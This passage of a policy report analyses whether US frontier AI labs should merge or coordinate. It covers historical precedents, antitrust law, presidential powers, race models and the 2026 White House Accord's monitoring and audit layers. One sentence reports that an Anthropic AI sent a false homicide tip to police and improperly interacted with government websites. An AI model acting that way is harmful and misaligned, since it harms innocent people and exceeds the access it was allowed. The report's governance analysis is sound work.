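That calculation assumes everybody pays. If firms can choose their contributions and receive the results anyway, each has a reason to let the others pay. Of the arrangements compared in the models that Flamm and Wang review, joint research produces the largest amount of useful research when funding is agreed and the smallest when it is voluntary. Sematech's original plan set each member's dues at 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum and a maximum.

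Irwin and Klenow's *High Tech R&D Subsidies* compared Sematech members with other chip companies and found that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. Irwin and Klenow thought that the members had stopped duplicating one another's work, and that they would have had reason to do this without a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang found substantial errors in that study. With more companies and more years of data, they still thought Sematech had probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but their estimates were very uncertain. Even if spending did fall, that could mean less duplication or less research.

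The members' choices are better evidence. Three left in 1992, but the others increased their contributions when federal money ended in 1996, so they must have thought the research was worth the price. That does not show that the public got good value from the earlier subsidy.

Sematech's members had many customers and agreed that progress meant making smaller circuits at lower cost. Their failed experiments harmed nobody outside the industry. The members could share work on equipment because it did not determine which of them would win. AI labs could probably share tests for dangerous capabilities for the same reason, but not the training methods that keep them ahead. A 1984 law partly protected research groups like Sematech from antitrust law, but did not allow them to agree on prices.

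### What the cases suggest

| Case | Rivalry that remained | What followed | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patent pool | All the manufacturers | An end to the patent fight, uncertain effect on output | The shared knowledge was already public |
| Manhattan Project | Methods inside the project, and the Navy outside | A bomb in under three years, with little outside scrutiny | One customer and a clear test of success |
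| Livermore | Two laboratories under one owner | Smaller and safer warheads, some peer review | One customer that set the requirements |
| Defence mergers | A few firms for each product | Some efficiency gains, fewer suppliers | The buyer could block mergers |
| ULA | None until SpaceX | Reliable launches, and lower prices once a rival arrived | The main customer bore the cost of failure |
| Sematech | All the chip makers | Probably less duplication, and members kept paying | Little risk to outsiders |

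Six well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that organisations can pool a lot and still compete. Companies in the patent pool and Sematech shared knowledge but stayed separate, and the weapons laboratories competed under one owner. The two most centralised organisations, the Manhattan Project and ULA, achieved what the government wanted most, but in each case an outsider later supplied something valuable that the central organisation lacked. Abelson offered Groves another way to enrich uranium, and SpaceX gave the Air Force a cheaper rocket.

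In these cases, officials and companies combined their efforts to produce something sooner, more cheaply or more reliably. None did so to slow a technology that its developers considered too dangerous, so the main safety argument for merging the AI labs has no precedent here.

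## What the law allows

A deal between frontier labs would be subject to the same law as the merger of Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's rocket businesses. The antitrust agencies would presume the deal illegal, and the labs could not justify it legally just by showing that it made AI safer for the public. Existing law lets the president direct some of the labs' work, but he would almost certainly need a new law from Congress to merge them against their will.

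Cooperation between separate labs is easier. They can share safety tests and warnings with little legal risk, but a private agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

### How regulators would measure a deal

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), prohibits a company from buying another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government can act before customers are harmed. Companies must report large deals in advance, and the FTC or the Department of Justice can ask a court to block the deals.

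Both agencies usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which they calculate by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. A market of five labs with 20% each scores 5 × 400, or 2,000. If three of them merge, the new company has 60% and the score rises to 3,600 + 400 + 400, or 4,400.

| Deal among five equal labs | Merged lab's share | Index afterwards | Rise |
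|---|---|---|---|
| Two merge | 40% | 2,800 | 800 |
| Three merge | 60% | 4,400 | 2,400 |
| Four merge | 80% | 6,800 | 4,800 |
| All five merge | 100% | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the two agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). Every deal in the table would be presumed illegal on both grounds. Even a merger of two labs would have exceeded the looser limits in the 2010 guidelines, which were an index of 2,500 and a rise of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

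The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in February 2025 that the 2023 Merger Guidelines were still in effect (Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still relied on them. The guidelines do not bind judges, but the Supreme Court endorsed a presumption similar to theirs in 1963.

The five labs differ in size. If their market shares matched their shares of compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, the market would score about 2,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Even a merger of the two smallest, Meta and xAI, would add about 340 points, and the agencies would presume it illegal.

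The result depends on which companies count as competitors. Labs that wanted to merge would argue for a broad market that included open-weight models and foreign developers. If that market had ten equal companies, a merger of two would give the new company a 20% share and bring the concentration index to 1,200, so the presumption against the merger would not apply. But if the labs wanted to merge to end a race between a few leaders, they would have trouble arguing in court that they had many equal rivals.

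### The defences available to merging labs

The labs could try to rebut the presumption. The Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* describes three common arguments.

One defence is that a lab is about to fail. The lab would have to show that it would soon be unable to pay its debts, that bankruptcy could not rescue it, and that it had looked in good faith for a buyer who would do less damage to competition. Losses alone are not enough. In 2026 the FTC applied this test to Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that had lost more than $37 million the year before. FTC staff pressed the hospital to look beyond a large local rival, and it found another buyer. Ferguson and a fellow commissioner warned that "financial distress is not a blank check", according to The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026). This defence might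 help a frontier lab if investors lost faith in it, but it would first have to look for a buyer that was not another frontier lab.

Merging labs could also argue that new companies would soon replace the lost competition, citing xAI's rapid rise as an example. But the agencies check whether this argument fits the stated reason for the merger, and labs that were merging to end a race could hardly argue that new companies would soon join it.

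The labs could also point to efficiencies, such as training one model instead of five. They would need reliable evidence that customers would benefit quickly and that a contract could not achieve the same thing. Anthropic already rents a whole data centre from xAI, so labs can pool some compute by contract. The agencies also do not accept efficiencies as a reason for creating a monopoly, so this argument would fail for a merger of all five labs unless the market includes other strong competitors.

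### Whether safety counts

Public safety is not one of the listed defences, and the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in the closest precedent, from 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public, according to the case summary on Justia. Lexplug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* explains that judges may ask whether an arrangement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good.

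If labs defended a merger by saying that rivalry makes them cut corners, their argument would be much like the engineers'. The 1978 case concerned an agreement, not a merger, so it does not settle the question. But the agencies also disregard benefits outside the market they are examining.

Safety could still count as a form of product quality. The FTC gave weight to reliability when it approved the rocket merger, and a merged lab could argue that its models would make fewer mistakes for paying customers. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people in ways unrelated to what they buy from the lab, so a court would be least likely to consider the harm that a merger for safety would mainly aim to prevent.

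### Who else could challenge a deal

An administration that wanted a merger could decline to challenge it in court. State attorneys general can still sue to block mergers that affect their residents, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes.

States can sue over a merger that the federal government does not oppose. When Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion in 2026, the Department of Justice closed its investigation in June without objecting, but 12 states sued in July. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the states settled in September for promises about the merged company's conduct, including releasing 30 films a year in cinemas. A group of consumers also sued, and European and British regulators reviewed the deal. British regulators would have a clear interest in a merger of AI labs because Google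 DeepMind is based in London.

Informal encouragement from Washington would not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. If the labs merged "voluntarily" under official pressure, as Aschenbrenner predicted, they would still need a legal basis.

### OpenAI's charter and the 2023 approach to Anthropic

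In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The charter still contained this clause when the lawyer Nicholas Felstead examined it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He points out that the charter never defines a safety-conscious project or what counts as close to AGI, so OpenAI can decide for itself whether the clause applies. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

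OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it might also be illegal to carry out. OpenAI may decide on its own to stop competing, because antitrust law covers agreements and one company's decision is not an agreement. But the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and Felstead thinks a court might treat that arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The promise also does not cover ownership, so it does not commit OpenAI to a merger.

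OpenAI's directors considered a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, in the days after they dismissed Altman. Reuters reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the directors had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and combining the two companies, and that Amodei declined both. Ilya Sutskever, who was then on the board, confirmed in court testimony in 2025 that the two sides had discussed a merger. He was unsure which side had proposed it, and said it failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Altman returned within a week, so no regulator reviewed the idea.

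### What the president could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law that people most often mention as a way to take control of the labs. It gives the president several powers that he could use on them:

- He can require a company to accept government contracts and complete them before other work.
- He can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which might include chips and data centres.
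- He can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production.
- He can require companies to provide information. President Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he ordered labs to report their safety tests.

None of these powers expressly allows a president to take a company's shares or merge it with a rival. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The threat in February to use the Act against Anthropic concerned the supply of its technology, not ownership of the company.

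In AI 2027, the president uses the Act to close five labs' frontier projects and sell most of their compute to the leader. A real president might defend this as allocating facilities. The labs could answer that forcing a company to sell its main assets amounts to a seizure, and they could cite a strong precedent. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

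The Defense Production Act is more useful if the labs agree to work together. Under section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps provide for national defence. The companies then have a defence if they are sued under antitrust law for carrying out the agreement. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

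Labs could perhaps use a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act to pool compute for a defence project or to share warnings about cyberattacks. A joint slowdown would be harder to qualify, because officials would have to accept that it helped national defence, and the current administration has mostly argued the opposite. No lab would have to join, so section 708 could not bring all the labs into one project if any of them refused.

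### When Congress would have to legislate

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could take over unwilling labs, ban frontier training outside the project or protect a full merger from antitrust suits. Congress would also have to provide the money.

Congress could give the federal government a monopoly on AI training above a certain size. It did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of the country's nuclear material and of almost all the plants that made it. Eight years later, Congress let private companies build reactors. If the AI project were part of the federal government, antitrust law would probably not apply to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the Postal Service was exempt for this reason.

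The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the companies without paying their owners would face a constitutional challenge as well as a political one. Compensation could cost a great deal. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is most of what Congress appropriates in a year for defence, education and other programmes. Senator Sanders's plan would collect shares through a tax, but the companies would probably ask a court to treat it as a taking.

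### What separate labs may agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead expects courts to allow joint testing and the sharing of incident reports under this rule. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption.

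An agreement to pause development is riskier because it limits what the labs produce. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- If a lab stops by its own choice, without an agreement, it runs little legal risk.
- If labs sign a contract to pause whenever one member's model fails a safety test, the risk is considerable, because a court could condemn the contract as an output restriction.
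- If each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when told to, one lab's failed test would still hold back the others. The auditor's independence would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires them all to pause, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The last version is a common rule, which in Gan's model can slow a race as much as a merger does.

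The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of the 1984 law that helped Sematech, protects some joint research. Courts must judge covered projects by the rule of reason. If companies notify the government in advance, they owe damages equal to the harm a project caused, instead of the usual three times that amount. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products, so it may not protect a pause. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the protection as only partial.

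Labs can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before they act. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop a state or a private company from suing. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

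### Felstead's proposed reforms

Felstead surveys four changes that would give labs more certainty:

1. Congress could amend the research Act to cover pauses tied to specific dangers, provided they were open, temporary and subject to review.
2. It could pass an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cyber threats.
3. The antitrust agencies could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety work.
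4. The Department of Justice could encourage labs to request review letters.

Only the first of these directly addresses a joint slowdown. The old guidelines would not have helped the leading labs much. They offered a safe harbour to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and to research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. A single project that included all five frontier labs would have no American competitor at the frontier.

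Felstead presents these as starting points for discussion. He accepts that most safety cooperation may already be legal, so his case depends on the claim that legal uncertainty deters labs from cooperating. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, which is some evidence for this claim. But a lab may also find antitrust law a convenient reason not to share.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety cooperation between labs or at least make it possible, for example by issuing antitrust waivers. Three days later, OpenAI's Lehane said no waiver was necessary and compared the labs' talks to safety cooperation between airlines.

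Both men could be right under present law, because they may have been discussing different things. Amodei wanted the labs to be able to limit the pace of development together. Lehane was talking about discussions that, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, seemed to concern safety cooperation more than a slowdown.

Gomez, of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that an exemption would let the dominant labs write the rules for everyone else, Yildirim reported. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

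Other officials left more room for cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concrete concern, and the department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Neither position would clearly allow the labs to agree on when to release models.

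The companies kept asking for an exemption, and by 7 October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about one broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The main bill on the subject, which Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July, is much narrower. It would let labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models, but it would not authorise a joint pause. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes the bill as a narrow carve-out. The bill's text was reportedly part of the annual defence bill by September.

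The antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly oppose a special exemption. Their most common answer, when the Chamber asked them in November, was that Congress should leave the law alone and the agencies should issue guidance. One specialist preferred guidance to relying on existing principles alone, because the Chamber's wording of the latter option seemed to encourage officials to trade off competition against safety, which the engineers' case may forbid. The Chamber published a selection of comments, not a representative survey.

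The Justice Department formed a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, with Woodward as one of its leaders. On 3 December it announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance does not address what agreements labs may make with one another.

A court may have to address the question first. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, because courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal in itself. Amodei's essay and Altman's public support for it are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs could investigate the talks that Lehane said three labs had been holding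 for weeks, though talks about safety are not the same as a promise to slow down.

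## Ways to get the benefits without a merger

Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to agree on a slowdown, but Congress could impose one on all of them. In Gan's model, that would slow the race as much as a merger while leaving the companies separate. Most arrangements that labs could adopt without a new law would let each lab go as fast as it liked.

### One rule for every lab

Under a single rule for all labs, Congress or a regulator would cap the share of compute that each lab could use to make its models more capable. Inspectors would check how each lab used its chips, and the regulator would punish any lab that exceeded the cap. The labs could still compete on price, products and safety.

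Gan compares this with a single lab that slows down by choice. In his main case, three labs each spend half their compute on capability research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| New share for capability research | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all three must | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
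| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, one lab almost stops its capability research, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. The same limit on all three labs lowers the risk by 69 points. A much looser rule that held every lab to 10% would also lower the risk more than one lab nearly stopping alone.

Most of the 18-point drop in risk comes from the restrained lab no longer adding danger of its own. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not changed their behavior. The rivals also slow down a little because each now has one serious competitor instead of two, which lowers their racing hurdle from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month.

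Rivals may even speed up when one of several evenly matched labs slows only slightly. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the base value each lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is three times the base value for three labs and 15 times for five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, competitors should respond to one firm's convincing commitment to caution by slowing down too, as UChicago Harris explains, and every firm can end up better off.

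In Gan's model, a promise by all the labs to slow down would not hold without enforcement. Once they had all slowed to 0.06%, another month of delay would lower the total danger by only 0.25%, but each lab would need a reduction of 8.3% to consider the delay worthwhile. Each would therefore gain by speeding up again, especially if it could do so secretly.

Enforcement would be difficult because labs use the same chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and some experiments have more than one purpose. A waiting period between models, like the one Amodei proposed, would be easier to check. But a lab could spend the wait preparing to move faster afterwards.

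### If every lab published its findings

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published each capability finding immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, which would remove both of the reasons that make them race:

- No lab could get ahead, so going faster would not improve its chance of winning the prize.
- A lab could no longer keep the whole time saving from its research while bearing a third of the danger. With three labs, its extra work would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much danger. It would therefore weigh time against danger just as the labs would if they decided together.

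In Gan's model, where labs can copy everything the others discover, they would spend an average of 0.06% of their compute on capability research, the same as if they decided jointly. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can make a race more dangerous, but in their model a team learns only how skilled its rivals are.

Real publication falls short of this. If a lab publishes after a delay, it keeps a head start for that long. If it holds some research back, it has a private reason to speed up again, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that it was withholding anything. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Limiting publication to American labs would mean keeping secrets that thousands of people at competing companies knew.

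### When rivals can pace each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without any outside rule. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a standstill to a fixed maximum. The firms do not control safety research, which advances at a steady speed below that maximum. A disaster becomes possible only once the leading firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

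Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. In a hypothetical example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Advancing at top speed increases a firm's profits by 40% a year and reduces its rival's by 20% a year.

- If both race, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year.
- If both pace, they grow by 10%.
- If one firm paces while the other races, the slower firm's profits do not grow at all.

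Racing together therefore adds ten points of growth, and slowing down alone costs a firm 20. If the danger is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give these results:

| Yearly hazard past the safe level | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 20% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

Greater danger makes cooperation easier because both firms have more to lose. But in this example the firms would tolerate almost a 10% chance of disaster every year, a risk the public might not accept. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

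Between 10% and 20%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can get there alone, because a firm that slows down while the other keeps racing loses its lead. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible public commitment or a regulator's announcement might be enough to move both from racing to pacing.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the strategy Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then the two advance side by side. If the firms have already gone far past the safe level, waiting for safety research is no longer worthwhile for them, so they keep racing. Pacing would therefore have to start early.

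Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a new model stays inside a firm for four months before release, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos. A firm that secretly raced would make four months of full-speed progress while its rival made only two months' worth. By the time the rival noticed and began to race, it would be two months behind and could not catch up.

Pacing still works with longer delays when the danger is greater. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 25% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about eight months at a yearly hazard of 11%, about 17 months at 12%, and about four years at 15%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

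Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside a lab, could shorten the delay. For this to work, the evaluator would have to tell rivals, or someone the rivals trusted, when the lab sped up. Labs that already limit evaluators' access to protect trade secrets might resist.

The two firms in this model could coordinate their pace by watching and responding to each other, which would carry less antitrust risk than signing a contract. But the United States has five frontier labs, and one lab determined to race could make the others speed up. The model also leaves out any way for the firms to speed up safety research.

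### The White House Accord and an industry regulator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. It must also keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
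2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

The Accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. It has no legal force, although it leaves open turning its steps into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

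At the start of December 2026, the Accord was still mostly a set of plans. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the six companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have the board committees meet by then.

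The Accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model it leaves the race unchanged. The audits could still reduce risk if they made labs put more work into safety, though racing labs would offset part of that benefit by speeding up. The Accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, which makes it harder for customers and rivals to act on them.

The leading labs have also been planning their own standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing one before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory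 Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must also approve FINRA's rules. An AI body without a similar law could expel a lab, but the lab could keep training models. The body would also have less protection against large members writing the rules to suit themselves.

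In late October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the companies as still working on different versions of self-government. By then, the White House had made one demand that it called "not optional". After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites, officials said that labs must report security incidents and repair the harm. These reports could give the government and the public some of the warnings that rival labs now provide, but only after something has gone wrong.

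### Federal testing before release

A federal law could also require testing at labs that refused to volunteer. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to do this, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

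The prospects for mandatory tests look poor under this administration. VandeHei and Allen write that Trump has no interest in new regulations. In August, White House officials met the main AI companies to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models, but they kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for stricter safety rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

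Mandatory tests would remove one reason to cut corners, because no lab would fall behind its rivals by testing properly. They would also give the government its own evidence about each model. But if tests were required only before release, a lab could use a trained model to speed up its research while it waited for approval. To slow the race, a testing law would need to cover internal use as well.

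### One project for training and several companies for products

The mildest form of merger would centralise only pre-training and safety testing, and leave companies to adapt and sell the models. In Davidson's fuller version, the project could also do the later training needed for pre-training and safety testing, including making AI agents that help with research. The companies, of which there would be more than five, would test for dangers in particular uses, such as medicine.

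The law would forbid everyone else to increase the compute used in pre-training, so the project would have no American rival in that work. The law would also forbid the project to sell services, so it could not charge monopoly prices or use profits for lobbying. Outsiders would monitor it closely. Davidson thinks more work is needed to find out whether such limits could hold.

Labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. If the companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they might simply race at that stage, but if the law restricted it too, they would have less room to offer different products.

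The other problem is that the project's research agents would need to be more capable than any AI outside it to speed up its own work. Its leaders would then have the kind of exclusive access that Forethought's coup report warns about, even if they never sold anything. Sharing each new model with the companies would reduce that advantage, but every company that held the weights would be another place to steal them from. The project could instead keep the weights and let companies use the models remotely, but its leaders could then cut a company off more easily.

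### Selling older weights to rivals

Another way to limit the leading lab's power is Hadshar and Davidson's proposed rule that it must sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. A regulator would have to measure effective compute and stop the lab from setting a price nobody would pay.

The rule allows a lead of about 11 months at recent rates of progress, so it would matter only once one lab was further ahead than that. If AI made research 20 times as fast, 11 months of progress at the old pace would take about two and a half weeks. A rule based on effective compute would adjust to this speedup, but one that released weights a year after training would release them far too late.

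The regulator could also set a smaller gap. If the leader had to sell any model trained with half as much effective compute, rivals could stay within about three and a half months. A smaller gap would bring the rule closer to Gan's ideal of immediate publication and reduce what a lab gains by going faster. Selling only to approved American labs would give foreign rivals less than open publication would, though more companies would have valuable weights to protect. The rule would also reduce the reward for invention, which is good if capability research is going too fast and bad otherwise.

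### Fewer labs and a cautious public one

A government could reduce the number of frontier labs without merging them all into one. For example, it could issue two or three licences for training runs above a certain size and then support the labs that held them, in line with Dziuda's advice.

Two or three labs could still check one another's work and offer customers a choice. The evidence from hard-disk drives suggests that innovation would suffer much less than under a monopoly. But in Gan's model, going from five labs to three lowers the risk only from 81% to 75%. Officials would also have to decide which companies could stay in the business, and those excluded would have reason to accuse them of favouritism.

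Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public lab can help "in some environments", partly because private firms become more cautious in response. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is developing something similar.

The public lab would have to be competitive to reduce the risk by much. Suppose four equally matched labs are racing, only the winner's AI matters, and a private lab's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all four labs are private, the overall risk is 30%. If one is a public lab whose AI has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls to about 24%. But if the public lab is so slow that it has only a one in 20 chance of winning, the risk is still almost 29%.

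The public lab therefore has to be fast enough to have a real chance, while spending more on safety than its rivals. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so this would be expensive. Private labs might also respond by hurrying. In the example with equal odds, the benefit disappears if their risk rises to about 38%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the opposite reaction, but Congress could not be sure of it before paying for the lab.

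A public lab could do safety research, test private models and give the government its own experts, even if it never won the AI race. Those benefits depend on its leaders staying committed to caution. A president who wanted to beat China could order the lab to race, which would add another competitor.

### How the alternatives compare with a merger

The table describes each arrangement as if it worked broadly as its supporters intend. The entries are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements with AI.

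| Arrangement | Race pressure | Pooled resources | Security | Independent checks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule on pace | Very low if enforced | None | As many targets, more time to prepare | Rival labs and inspectors | Labs stay separate, and a regulator controls the pace |
| Immediate publication | Very low in theory | All findings, but no chips | Foreign rivals get the methods | Anyone can study the findings | Widely spread |
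| Mutual pacing with evaluators | Low if danger is high and progress visible | None | Little change | Rival labs and evaluators | Little change |
| Accord and industry body | Little change | Safety standards | Better if audits find weaknesses | Auditors without a common standard | Large labs help write the rules |
| Federal testing | Little change unless it covers internal use | Shared tests | Better if tests cover it | Rival labs and government testers | Government can block a release |
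| Training-only project | Low, unless the race moves to later training | Chips and staff for pre-training | One main target, plus any copies of the weights | Companies can examine finished models | High if the project escapes its limits |
| Sale of older weights | Little change while labs are level | Older models | More copies to protect | Rivals can study the leader's older models | Limits a runaway leader |
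| Two or three labs | Somewhat lower, mainly with two | Some | Fewer targets | One or two rivals | More concentrated than now |
| Cautious public lab | Lower only if private labs respond with caution | Public safety research | One more target | One more expert lab | Government has its own frontier AI |
| Full merger | None among American labs | Everything | One very valuable target | No American rival | Most concentrated |
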